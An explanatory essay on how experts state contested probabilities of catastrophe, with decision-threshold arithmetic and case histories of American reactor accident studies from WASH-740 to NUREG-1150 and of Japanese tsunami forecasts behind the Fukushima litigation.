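# Communicating contested probabilities of catastrophe: single figures, ranges and withheld numbers

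## What a contested probability is and how it can be stated

A contested probability is an estimate of an event's likelihood, made when the evidence is thin, experts disagree and the answer bears on a political choice. Governments want such estimates before they license a reactor, order a mass vaccination or write rules for a new technology. The events are usually rare, and some have never happened, so experts cannot rely on counting past cases alone. They have to use judgement, and then choose how to present it to the people who will act on it.

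Suppose the mayor of a port city protected by an old sea wall asks an engineer how likely a storm surge is to flood the city in the next thirty years. The engineer can answer in five ways.

| Format | The engineer's answer | What the mayor still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | "8%." | How firm the figure is |
| Range | "Between 3% and 20%. I'd be surprised by anything outside that." | Which part of the range deserves most weight |
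| Likelihood word | "Unlikely." | What number the engineer has in mind |
| Scenario without a probability | "A five-metre surge would top the wall and flood 40,000 homes." | Whether to expect such a surge |
| No number | "I can't give you a figure." | Whether anyone has one |

A range needs a label explaining what it represents, because the same two figures could show one expert's uncertainty, the output of a model or the differences between experts. A scenario needs a label too. Planners often work from a "reasonable worst case", a severe but plausible course of events, and usually publish it without its probability. A hospital can use the scenario to estimate how many beds it would need, but it also needs the probability to judge whether the beds are worth buying.

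People can agree on a likelihood word without noticing that they mean different probabilities by it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a founder of the profession, later asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that their answers ranged from 1:4 to 4:1 (20% to 80%). Some institutions, such as the UN's climate panel, avoid this problem by publishing a numerical meaning for each word.

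Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) divide the formats more finely in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, with nine steps from a full probability distribution down to an outright denial that uncertainty exists. A bare point estimate can rank low on their scale. For example, they class a calculator that gives a patient a 12.3% risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years under "no mention of uncertainty", because the patient learns that the outcome is uncertain but not how far off the 12.3% might be.

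### Chance, ignorance and disagreement

The engineer's 8% combines two kinds of uncertainty. The first, which statisticians call aleatory uncertainty, comes from chance variation in the storms of the next thirty years, which nobody can know in advance. The second, epistemic uncertainty, comes from the engineer not knowing whether the wall's foundations are sound. A survey of the foundations would reduce only the second.

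Van der Bles and colleagues use a coin to show how uncertainty from chance mixes with uncertainty from lack of knowledge. Someone flips the coin and covers it without looking. The result is now fixed, but the right probability for heads is still a half, because the person guessing doesn't know the result. If the coin came from a trickster, it may have two heads, and then the half itself is in doubt. Most forecasts of catastrophe resemble this last case, because the doubt is at least as much about the model behind the number as about chance.

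Expert spread, the difference between the figures that experts give, is separate from both. Two engineers may each be quite confident, one giving 1–2% and the other 20–25%. If ten engineers all give 0.1–20%, they are all very uncertain but there is no spread. Van der Bles and colleagues quote Barack Obama describing a case of spread in a 2011 documentary. Some intelligence officers had put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in the suspected compound at 30 or 40%, others at 80 or 90%. Obama concluded that it was "basically 50–50", a figure that none of the officers he described had given.

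### Four reasons why there may be no number

The last row of the table covers four situations, and the mayor ought to react differently to each.

Sometimes nobody has calculated the figure. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, searched the publications of the US Department of Homeland Security for the likelihood of a terrorist attack and found only words such as "high", "imminent" and "persistent". The department may have had an unpublished figure. But a National Research Council committee spent nearly two years examining the department's methods and found no risk analysis adequate for its decisions, except on natural disasters, which makes it more likely that nobody had calculated one.

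In other cases officials keep all or part of an assessment private. The British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons drew on intelligence assessments that contained warnings about how limited the evidence was. An official inquiry, the Butler Review, later concluded that the dossier had dropped those warnings or not made them clear enough. The missing material was caveats rather than a probability, but the public still knew less than the assessors about how weak the case was.

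An institution can also publish a figure and then withdraw it. If the institution does not explain why, people who remember the figure have to work out whether it found an error, lost faith in the method or gave way to pressure.

Finally, an expert can refuse to give a number. In July 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for his P(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis replied that he had no such number because "it would imply a level of precision that is not there". He called the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible", so he did answer in words, but they rule out only the lowest probabilities.

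### What a figure has to specify

Fridman explained his question as the probability that human civilisation destroys itself. He did not specify a time period, and his wording covers nuclear war as well as AI, so two people could give very different answers without disagreeing about anything.

In a 2005 survey on avian flu, researchers asked for the probability that the H5N1 virus would become an efficient human-to-human transmitter within the next three years, and defined "efficient" as able to pass through at least two generations of human infection. Most of the public health experts answered around 10%, and a minority answered higher. A second group, made up of technology experts, gave higher figures. Because the question was exact, the gap between the groups was a real difference of opinion, and anyone could check after three years whether the virus had become an efficient transmitter.

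People can misread even a familiar forecast when the event isn't clearly defined. According to Issues in Science and Technology, people have a feeling for what 70% means, but many don't know whether a 70% chance of rain refers to the share of the day, the share of the area or the chance of measurable rain at the weather station, which is its meaning in the United States. The period matters just as much. A flood with a 1% chance each year has about a 26% chance over thirty years, if the years are independent, and an official who quotes one figure to someone expecting the other badly misleads them.

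A conditional projection gives the probability of an outcome under stated assumptions. For example, an engineer may estimate the probability that a city will flood if it does nothing, without predicting that it will do nothing. If the city then builds a barrier that prevents the flood, readers who missed the condition may later accuse the engineer of raising a false alarm.

A well-defined figure is still hard to test against a single outcome. If H5N1 doesn't spread, that refutes neither the expert who gave it 10% nor the one who gave it 70%. People can check calibration over many forecasts, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. American rain forecasts are well calibrated, but the foreign policy experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed for years were generally overconfident. Forecasters of unprecedented catastrophes have no comparable record,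 which is a large part of why their figures stay contested.

### When the number changes the decision

How exact a probability has to be depends on what someone means to do with it. Suppose a precaution costs C, the disaster would cause a loss L, and the precaution would avert a share r of that loss. If the disaster has probability p without the precaution, the precaution saves prL on average. It is worth buying when prL is greater than C, which is to say when p exceeds the decision threshold:

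p* = C / (rL)

The rule comes from weather forecasting. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, traces it to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. The simplest version has no r because it assumes that protection averts all of the loss. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* makes this assumption, but it holds for few defences against catastrophe.

Suppose the port city can buy a barrier for $1 billion that would avert half of a $100 billion loss. The barrier is worth building if the probability of the loss is above a threshold of 1 / (0.5 × 100), or 2%. The engineer's range of 3–20% is entirely above that threshold, so the city should build whether the true figure is 5% or 15%. A range of 0.1–20% has the same upper end but does not determine whether to build, because the threshold falls inside it. An error in a probability costs money only when it puts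 the figure on the wrong side of the threshold. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) makes this point about combined forecasts.

The method used to combine forecasts can determine the decision. Suppose one engineer gives a probability of 0.2% and another gives 10%. Their ordinary average is 5.1%, which is high enough for the city to build, but their geometric mean (the square root of the product) is 1.4%, which is too low. Anyone who reports differing expert forecasts as one figure has chosen a way to combine them, whether or not they mention it.

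The rule can also be used backwards, to find how likely an attack must be to justify the spending. Mueller and Stewart estimated that American governments had raised annual spending on homeland security and intelligence by $75 billion after 2001. They assumed that the increase removed 45% of the risk, and calculated how many attacks would have to occur without the increase for it to pay for itself. The answer was 1,667 a year for attacks that each did $100 million of damage, and one every thirty years for a nuclear explosion in a large city that did $5 trillion. Few people would believe the first figure, but the second is open to argument, and the argument depends on the likelihood that the department had not published. A government that spends the money acts as if that likelihood were above the break-even rate, even if it publishes no number.

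The formula assumes that probability is the right measure of uncertainty, though some theorists would use separate figures for belief and plausibility. It also requires the probability to be well calibrated. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) attaches this condition to the rule even for icy roads, where forecasters get plenty of practice.

Risk neutrality is a stronger assumption. The formula treats a certain loss of $1 billion as equivalent to a 1% chance of losing $100 billion, but a city that the larger loss would bankrupt would prefer the certain loss. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considered a hazard that strikes one day in thirty and costs a tenth of the potential loss to guard against. A warning system gave false alarms on 8% of the safe days when tuned to minimize average loss and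 on 23% when tuned to limit extreme losses. People who mainly fear ruin should therefore act at lower probabilities than p*.

The formula also needs a value for the loss, L. *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020) points out that the downsides of a policy are social, political and psychological as well as financial, and that they differ between policymakers and the public. It suggests trying several values to see whether the answer changes. For the port city, a loss of $500 billion lowers the threshold to 0.4%, but a loss of $50 billion raises it to 4%, which falls inside the 3–20% range that had seemed to settle the matter. Some disputes that appear to be about probability are actually about the size of the loss.

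### Mean and median

An expert who is unsure of a probability but wants to give one figure must choose how to summarize that uncertainty, and for rare disasters the usual summaries, such as the mean and the median, are far apart. Uncertainty about small probabilities is often skewed because the true value can't fall below zero but could be many times the central guess. Analysts often describe such uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve.

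Suppose an expert's uncertainty about the probability follows a lognormal distribution. The median is 1%, so the true figure is as likely to be above 1% as below it, and the 95th percentile is ten times the median, at 10%. The standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is then ln 10 / 1.645, or about 1.40. The mean is the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), or about 2.7%. The expert can therefore honestly report either the median of 1% or the mean of 2.7%, and the barrier's 2% threshold lies between them.

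For a risk-neutral decision the mean is the right choice, because the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability. But the mean depends heavily on the upper tail, where experts know least. If the 95th percentile were twenty times the median instead of ten, the mean would be about 5.2 times the median. The median is less sensitive to that tail, but medians can't simply be added together. Lewis (1985), in *Medians and Means in Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, complained that reactor studies customarily reported medians, and that summing them across different accident sequences to get an overall risk was an error. If ten sequences each have a median frequency of one in a million a year and the same skew as above, the medians sum to ten in a million, while the mean frequency of an accident from any of the ten is about 27 in a million.

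### Why experts publish or hold back

The main reason for giving a number is that people will otherwise supply their own. *Communicating scientific uncertainty* (Fischhoff and Davis, 2014) warns that without a clear statement of uncertainty, decision-makers may put too much or too little faith in the science. A number also lets others compare it with a threshold and check the forecaster's record. But some experts, including Hassabis, fear false precision, and a 2007 American intelligence estimate on Iraq gave no numbers for its likelihood words for the same reason. Others expect to be misunderstood, or to be blamed if the forecast later looks wrong. Those who do publish a number have reasons to leave out the range. The economist Charles Manski observed in the National Academy of Sciences' *Communicating Uncertainty* (2018) that science rewards strong findings and that the public wants unequivocal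 answers.

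## American reactor accident studies, 1957 to 1990

For more than thirty years American regulators tried to work out how likely a large reactor accident was. They published estimates of the possible damage without calculating its probability, withheld an update, issued a point estimate, withdrew their support for it and then redid the work. Until January 1975 the regulator was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also promoted nuclear power. Congress abolished it because the two jobs conflicted, and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

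### A worst case and its unpublished update

In 1957 Congress was preparing a law on compensation for nuclear accidents and wanted to know how bad one could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory answered with a report known as WASH-740. Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the report's worst case began with a sudden loss of cooling water. If the emergency cooling and the containment building also failed, the accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage.

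Brookhaven did not calculate how likely such an accident was. The AEC instead polled experts and called the probability "exceedingly low", around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), while admitting that nobody would ever know it exactly. *WASH-1400*, a history booklet written for the NRC (Bartel, 2016), reports that some of the experts refused to give any figure because doing so would lend credence to the idea that anyone could produce one. Demis Hassabis later refused to give a P(doom), a probability of catastrophe from AI, on similar grounds.

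Opponents of nuclear power quoted the report's estimate of deaths for years, and Dixy Lee Ray, who later chaired the AEC, called the report an albatross. In 1964 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supported the industry, asked for an update, hoping for better results. Frank Pittman, the AEC's head of reactor research, warned that applying the same methods to bigger reactors might produce estimates of bigger disasters, and the update did produce them.

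The AEC then looked for a probability that would put the damage in context. A contractor, Planning Research Corporation, used the little operating data available and found that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. That allowed for two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, mixing judgement with failure data, came out between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. Even at the pessimistic end, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The staff judged both estimates useless. (Bartel credits the second estimate to the contractor too, so the two histories disagree about who produced it.)

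The AEC decided not to publish the update. Neither history names who made the decision, but Bartel attributes it to the report's flaws and its likely effect on public relations. The AEC did tell the Joint Committee that the consequences had grown with the size of the plants. It refused to release the update to anti-nuclear groups and, in 1970, to Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, though it promised him a new study. The AEC released the update in 1973, after Myron Cherry, a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups, threatened to sue and the agency's leaders concluded that they had no choice. The public then learned that the estimated worst case had risen to perhaps 45,000 deaths.

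### How the 1975 study arrived at a number

The promised study became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it, and Saul Levine of the AEC ran it from day to day. Sixty people worked on it for three years at a cost of about $4 million. They analysed two reactors in detail and applied the results to the 100 or so the country expected to have by 1980.

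The AEC's leaders wanted a reassuring result from Rasmussen's study. One manager hoped that it would "bury" WASH-740. Commissioner James Ramey resisted any calculation of deaths until Rasmussen could show that accidents were improbable, and told colleagues, "If it shows just one human life, I'm against it." Rasmussen won approval in May 1973 with a rough estimate that the chance of a meltdown with serious health effects was one in a million, before he had done much of the analysis.

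The analysis used two kinds of diagram. To draw an event tree, an analyst starts with an initial failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and adds a fork for each safety system that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the forks is one possible accident. A tree with n headings, counting the initial failure, has 2ⁿ⁻¹ paths, but many of them are physically impossible. For example, electric pumps cannot work if the plant has lost all its electricity. The team cut about 130,000 paths to 650 by removing impossible ones, and then to 78 by dropping those much less likely than others with a similar release of radioactivity.

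When the failures on a path are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years and emergency cooling fails one time in 100, a break followed by a cooling failure has a probability of one in a million per reactor-year.

The event tree needs a failure probability for each safety system, but few of these systems had ever failed, so the team estimated the probabilities with fault trees, which work backward from a system's failure to its causes. The study's example is a loss of electricity to the safety systems. The systems need alternating current to run and direct current to switch it on, so losing either disables them. If each current has a failure probability of 0.001, the analyst adds the two probabilities and gets about 0.002. The alternating current fails only if both the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators fail, so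 the analyst multiplies those probabilities. If the grid had a failure probability of 0.02 and the diesels 0.05, the product would be 0.001. A full tree continues in this way down to relays, gaskets and operators' mistakes.

Multiplying the probabilities of individual failures gives far too low a result when the failures share a cause. If a single fire has a 0.005 chance of disabling both the grid connection and the diesels, the chance of losing alternating current rises from 0.001 to about 0.006, and adding another diesel in the same room does little to help. The team searched for these common-cause failures at every stage but could not prove that it had found them all.

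The team also had little data for the bottom of the trees. Reactors had run for too few years to give reliable failure rates for most components, so the team borrowed figures from coal plants and chemical works. It gave each failure rate an uncertainty range. For most, the top of the range was 10 or 100 times the bottom, and for a few it was 1,000 times. A computer then picked a random value from each component's range, calculated the probability that the whole system would fail, and repeated this many times to get a range for that probability.

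The final estimates of the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, were about 6 in 100,000 per reactor-year for pressurized water reactors and 3 in 100,000 for boiling water reactors. The team averaged and rounded these to 5 in 100,000, or 1 in 20,000. It set an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, or 1 in 3,333, which it wrote the true value would "almost certainly" not exceed. Engineers now use core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the fuel.

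This result was awkward for a study meant to reassure, because it was fifty times the one in a million that people in the industry had often quoted. The main causes were also unexpected. The team found that small leaks and routine shutdowns followed by equipment failures were about ten times more likely to end in a meltdown than the sudden rupture of a large pipe, which designers had concentrated on.

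Running 100 reactors for 40 years adds up to 4,000 reactor-years. If each reactor has a constant 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per year and the reactors fail independently, the chance of at least one melt in that time is 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. At the upper bound of 1 in 3,333, it is about 70%. Rasmussen's team cautioned against extrapolating its figure to a future fleet, saying newer reactors would be safer. It also expected most melts to kill nobody outside the plant. It put the probability of an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at 1 in 100 million per reactor-year, which is about 1 in 25,000 over 4,000 reactor-years.

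### The executive summary

Few people outside the industry read the main report. Most relied on a twelve-page executive summary, in which the answer to "How likely is a core melt accident?" was 1 in 20,000, with no range. Notes under the graphs gave the uncertainty in the nuclear probabilities as a factor of five either way.

The summary mostly compared reactor risks with other risks. It put the chance that 100 reactors would cause 1,000 deaths at one in a million per year, the same as for a meteor. It gave a person living near a reactor one chance in 5 billion of dying in an accident there in any year, against one in 4,000 for a car crash. Wellock traces the comparisons to Ramey, who had wanted the study to compare nuclear risks with everyday ones. When Ray presented the first results to Congress in 1974, she compared the likelihood of a major accident to that of drawing four of a kind twice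 in poker.

Critics objected that the comparisons set well-measured risks, such as plane crashes, beside a reactor risk calculated from many guesses. The reactor figure could have been wrong by a large factor.

The graphs also counted only people who would die soon after an accident, which left out most of the deaths. The study put the probability of an accident that kills ten or more people quickly at 1 in 3 million per reactor-year, so the accident that it rated at one in a million would kill fewer than ten at first. The same accident would cause about 170 cancers a year at the peak, mostly over the following few decades, and so could cause thousands in all. The team printed the cancer figures later in the summary and explained in a footnote that it had left delayed harm out of the graphs because nobody had comparable data for other hazards.

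The NRC published the final version in October 1975 with a press release that repeated the comparisons and called the study "a soundly based and impressive work". The study's summary explicitly made no judgement about whether the risk was acceptable.

### The Lewis review and the withdrawal

Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, thought the study's presentation misled people about how certain its findings were. In 1977 he asked for an independent group to write a new summary. The NRC's chairman offered a technical review instead and appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis.

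Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the study's method sound and urged the NRC to use it more widely. They considered the study the most complete picture available of how reactor accidents might happen. But they found poor statistics, calculations that outsiders could barely follow, and replies to critics that evaded good points. They also thought the study's executive summary described the full report poorly.

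Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the probability was too high or too low, because they had no way to weigh the choices that had raised it against those that had lowered it. The study team had raised it by using cautious regulatory assumptions throughout the calculation and by giving little credit to operators who improvise their way out of trouble, as they had during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Other choices had lowered it, such as weak treatment of common causes and the dismissal of fires and earthquakes as negligible. Lewis's group was certain only that the error bands were too narrow, and it could not say by how much.

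Lewis repeated this on television in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, saying that his group had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure the team had "greatly understated the uncertainty". He thought Rasmussen agreed. The physicist Frank von Hippel, one of the seven, went further and doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone had established.

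The NRC responded on 18 January 1979 with a policy statement, which its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. The commissioners withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the Executive Summary", conceded that the peer review had been inadequate, and wrote that the NRC "does not regard as reliable" the study's numerical estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident. But they told the staff to keep using the parts of the study where the data were good enough, and supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, as the method had come to be called.

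Instructions to the staff turned this into rules. Anyone comparing reactors with other hazards had to state the wide uncertainty. Staff could use the method to rank accidents or compare two designs, but could not base a decision mainly on the study's probabilities. They could distribute the executive summary only with the Lewis report and the new statement.

A ranking of accident causes is often easier to defend than an estimate of their total probability. If all the failure rates in a calculation are too low by the same factor, the total will be wrong, but the order of the causes may still be correct. Omitting a common cause of several failures can make both the total and the ranking wrong.

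The New York Times reported the withdrawal under the headline "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study", which dropped the distinction between the study and its summary. The NRC had explained its decision better than many institutions do, but it offered no replacement for the number, so people who had believed the figure of 1 in 20,000 now knew only that the NRC no longer supported it.

Inside the NRC, the statement discouraged people from using the method at all. Tom Murley, who had helped to set up the study and later directed reactor regulation, recalled "a chilling effect on the staff". *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the NRC, quotes him and describes the method as dead for two months.

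Licensing decisions had depended on the study less than its publicity might suggest. A staff survey from December 1978 found many mentions of the study but only a few cases in which it had mattered, and three of these needed another look. Stephen Lewis (1979), a staff lawyer and not the physicist Lewis, sent the survey to an appeal board. Its criticism of the NRC's letters was stronger, because most had cited the study's results without properly explaining their uncertainty. It also included a staff complaint that relying on the study had contributed to bad decisions and to misleading statements to Congress.

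In a published reply based on its own earlier reviews, the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) argued that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and at most too low by a factor of four. EPRI conceded that the error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. Applied to the published figure, its corrections to the mean give a best guess of about 1 in 240,000 per reactor-year and a worst case of 1 in 5,000.

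EPRI had obvious reasons to want a lower number, and its contractor, Science Applications, had also worked on Rasmussen's study. That earlier work may have biased the contractor, but it also made the contractor familiar with the calculation. The reply at least took a position on a question that Lewis's group had left open. Walter Loewenstein, one of the group's seven reviewers, worked for EPRI and had signed the finding that nobody could tell whether the figure was high or low.

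### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks after the statement, on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Pumps failed, and a valve that had opened to relieve pressure stuck open, though the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water drained away while the operators, misled by their instruments, shut down pumps that the reactor needed.

The accident at Three Mile Island was a small leak made worse by human error, and Rasmussen's team had identified both as leading causes of a core melt. Lewis's group had complained six months earlier that the NRC's research and regulation did not yet reflect that finding. The accident made probabilistic risk assessment respectable, which the commissioners' careful wording had failed to do. Official inquiries called for wider use of it, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, considered it important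 in licensing, in judging new designs and in deciding what to inspect.

The team had been right about the type of accident but had not predicted the specific one that happened. Bartel notes that the pressurized reactor they analysed came from a different manufacturer, and that none of the study's accident paths had operators switching off the pumps because they had misread a meter. The containment building held most of the radioactivity, as the team had expected for such a melt, but none of this settled whether their estimate of 1 in 20,000 was right.

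### Safety goals and the 1990 study

A probability is more useful to a regulator who has decided how much risk to allow. In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed a curve setting the highest acceptable probability for each size of radioactive release. He made it stricter for large accidents because he believed the public minded one big accident more than many small ones. Two years later the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a common scale of acceptable risk for all technologies, and his calculations put nuclear power among the safest.

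The AEC's staff developed numerical goals through a dispute about accidents in which a reactor fails to shut down when it should. General Electric, which built reactors, put the odds of such an accident at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who later recruited Rasmussen, complained to his superiors of "fake probabilities". Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. During the dispute, the staff wrote down an informal goal of 1 in a million per reactor-year for a major accident, and 1 in 10 million for any single way it could happen.

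Wellock points out that nobody could verify such goals. By a standard rule of thumb, N reactor-years without an accident give 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/N per reactor-year. Confirming a rate of one in 10 million in this way would take 30 million accident-free reactor-years, or 300,000 years for a fleet of 100, so a regulator with such a goal has to rely on calculation.

When the NRC's staff recommended a safety objective for failed shutdowns, they used Rasmussen's core melt estimate as a benchmark. The 1978 survey listed this as one of three cases to be reconsidered. The staff were using an estimate of existing risk to help set the required level of safety, a judgement that Rasmussen's team had left to society. Lewis's group found that others had also misused Rasmussen's study to judge whether the risk was acceptable.

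By 1984 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had interim safety goals, and an industry programme reported that the risks were far below them. The NRC was also preparing a successor to Rasmussen's study, known as NUREG-1150, which covered five plants. It issued a draft in 1989 and, having conceded that peer review had failed the first time, commissioned a separate review of the new methods and conclusions. The final version appeared in December 1990. NUREG-1150 drew on more than 15 years of new data and gave results similar to those of 1975, though it found the plants somewhat safer. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both studies used the same general method and could have missed the same things.

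As with the port city's barrier, the choice between mean and median can determine whether a plant meets a goal, but the NRC has never relied on calculations alone. In its 1995 policy statement, it called for wider use of probabilistic methods as far as the data allowed, while keeping the older practice of requiring several independent layers of protection whatever their calculated reliability. It issued guidance in 1998 on using risk estimates to support changes to a plant's licence, and in 2004 on checking the quality of those estimates. A 2012 proposal would have formally organized all regulation around managing risk. By 2016 the NRC had not acted on it, and many of its rules still prescribed particular equipment and safety margins.

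### Checking the estimates against accidents

Rasmussen's team counted about 200 reactor-years of American commercial operation by 1975, when about 50 plants were running. At that pace, the total would have reached roughly 400 reactor-years by the time of Three Mile Island. For each estimate, the table shows the probability of at least one core melt in those 400 reactor-years, and in 4,000 (100 plants running for 40 years), if that estimate were the true rate.

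| Estimate | Rate per reactor-year | Chance of a melt in 400 reactor-years | Chance of a melt in 4,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI's best guess | 1 in 240,000 | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| 1975 study, central figure | 1 in 20,000 | 2% | 18% |
| EPRI's worst case | 1 in 5,000 | 8% | 55% |
| 1975 study, upper bound | 1 in 3,333 | 11% | 70% |

A melt so early is evidence against the central figure and even stronger evidence against EPRI's best guess. But calculating the rate immediately after an accident makes it look high. If the fleet instead completed 4,000 reactor-years with only that one melt, a 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 700. That interval excludes EPRI's best guess but includes both of the 1975 figures, which differ by a factor of six, so forty years of a large fleet's operation would not be enough to choose between them.

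The answer also depends on what counts as an accident. Rasmussen's event trees had no category for a partial melt, and the team treated doubtful cases as complete melts, so Three Mile Island counts by that convention. When the team checked its estimate against experience, it cited almost 2,000 reactor-years, including those of military reactors, without an accident "affecting the public". Three Mile Island might not count by that test, since it gave the public no significant dose of radiation, and the number of reactor-years is about ten times larger. The check on commercial experience covered only water-cooled reactors, so it would not have included a melt in any other design.

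Using the world's reactors gives more data, but reactors at the same site can fail together. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors, which can be counted as three damaged cores or as one accident. A formula that treats reactors as independent is wrong for either count.

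## Japanese earthquake forecasts: Fukushima and the Nankai Trough

Years before the 2011 tsunami, the operator of the Fukushima plant had an estimate that a wave could flood the site. The estimate was based on a 2002 forecast by the Earthquake Research Committee, a Japanese government panel. After the meltdowns, Japanese courts spent years deciding whether such an uncertain forecast had obliged anyone to act. The committee also publishes the probability of a huge earthquake along the Nankai Trough, off Japan's Pacific coast. It gave most prominence to one model's figure until September 2025, when it published two ranges instead.

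### The 2002 forecast

In a tsunami earthquake the fault slips unusually slowly, so people may feel little shaking even though the wave is large. A tsunami earthquake off the Sanriku coast of north-east Japan killed about 22,000 people in 1896. In 2002 the committee published an estimate of the chance of another in *三陸沖から房総沖にかけての地震活動の長期評価について*, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's long-term evaluation of the Japan Trench from Sanriku south to the Boso peninsula near Tokyo.

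It counted three tsunami earthquakes along those 800 kilometres in about 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, or one every 133 years. They had not clearly recurred in the same place, so the committee used a Poisson process, in which the chance is the same every year however long ago the last earthquake happened. Over thirty years this gives

1 − exp(−30/133) ≈ 20%

for the whole trench. The 1896 fault was about 200 kilometres long, a quarter of the total. The committee therefore expected such an earthquake in any particular stretch about once in 530 years, which gives about 6% over thirty years.

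Two of the three earthquakes happened off Sanriku, north of Fukushima, and the third, in 1677, happened off Boso, to the south. The committee reasoned that the plate boundary had the same structure all along the trench, so the next earthquake could strike anywhere on it. This inference depended heavily on the 1677 earthquake, the only one outside Sanriku, and some researchers placed its source closer to land. Excluding it would lower the 6% estimate to about 4%.

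A cover note warned that the records of past earthquakes were inadequate, that the figures contained errors, and that anyone using the figures for disaster planning should bear this in mind. For one type of earthquake in northern Sanriku, the committee gave a probability range of 0.007% to 5%. For central Sanriku, it called a large earthquake fairly unlikely but had too little data to calculate a probability.

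The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *三陸沖から房総沖にかけての地震活動の長期評価の一部改訂について* (2009), a partial revision, kept the 20% and 6% figures and added reliability grades from A to D. The tsunami earthquake got an A for its expected size but a C, or "rather low", for both its location and its probability. A C for probability meant that there were few past cases and new findings could change the figure greatly. The committee noted that the grade described how reliable the probability was, not how soon the earthquake might come.

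### The operator's 15.7 metres

In 2008 a subsidiary of the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), used the 2002 evaluation to estimate the largest tsunami that could reach Fukushima. The estimate was up to 15.7 metres, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The ground around the reactors was 10 metres above the local reference level, and a higher wave could enter the turbine buildings, which housed emergency power equipment.

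The 15.7 metres was a projection of how high the water would reach if such an earthquake struck nearby. The committee's 6% was the nearest thing to a probability of that happening.

Sakae Muto, then deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, responded in July 2008 by referring the matter to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). Asking for a second opinion on a disputed forecast is not unreasonable in itself, but the society's answer was unlikely to end the dispute because in 2002 it had published findings that one court considered inconsistent with the committee's. CNIC's *News Watch*, from an anti-nuclear group, says that employees had asked for protective measures and that the company's executive committee had approved them, but the executives delayed and then rejected them.

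### Whether the forecast obliged anyone to act

TEPCO's shareholders sued its former directors on the company's behalf, and two courts drew opposite conclusions from the 2002 evaluation. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court found that the evaluation had "a considerable scientific reliability", because leading researchers had compiled it, and took a similar view of the 15.7-metre estimate. It held that nuclear operators had a duty to prevent an accident even if the possibility was remote, and ordered four of the directors to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen.

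The Tokyo High Court cancelled the award in June 2025 and rejected the shareholders' own claim for 23.4 trillion yen. According to a news report carried by MarketBeat, the judges did not consider the forecast pressing enough to require immediate measures and found it understandable that the executives had felt no urgency. USALI's legal commentary *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* says the first court saw the forecast as a credible warning, while the second saw it as one opinion among many. It also cites critics who argue that the second ruling excuses executives who ignore a serious risk as long as the danger isn't imminent.

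The two courts may have been looking at the risk over different periods. A 6% chance over thirty years is about 0.2% a year, which hardly seems urgent to a manager planning next year's budget. But it is a substantial risk for a plant that will run for decades.

A weak forecast can still justify a precaution if the possible loss is large enough. If the forecast earthquake were certain to cause the District Court's figure of 13.3 trillion yen in losses, and its probability were 6%, a measure that reliably prevented the accident would be worth up to about 800 billion yen. Even if the committee had overestimated the probability tenfold, the measure would be worth up to about 80 billion. The calculation uses a loss known only in hindsight, and it leaves out what the residents lost. But it suggests that doubts about the forecast's reliability were not enough to justify doing nothing, unless every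 useful measure was very expensive.

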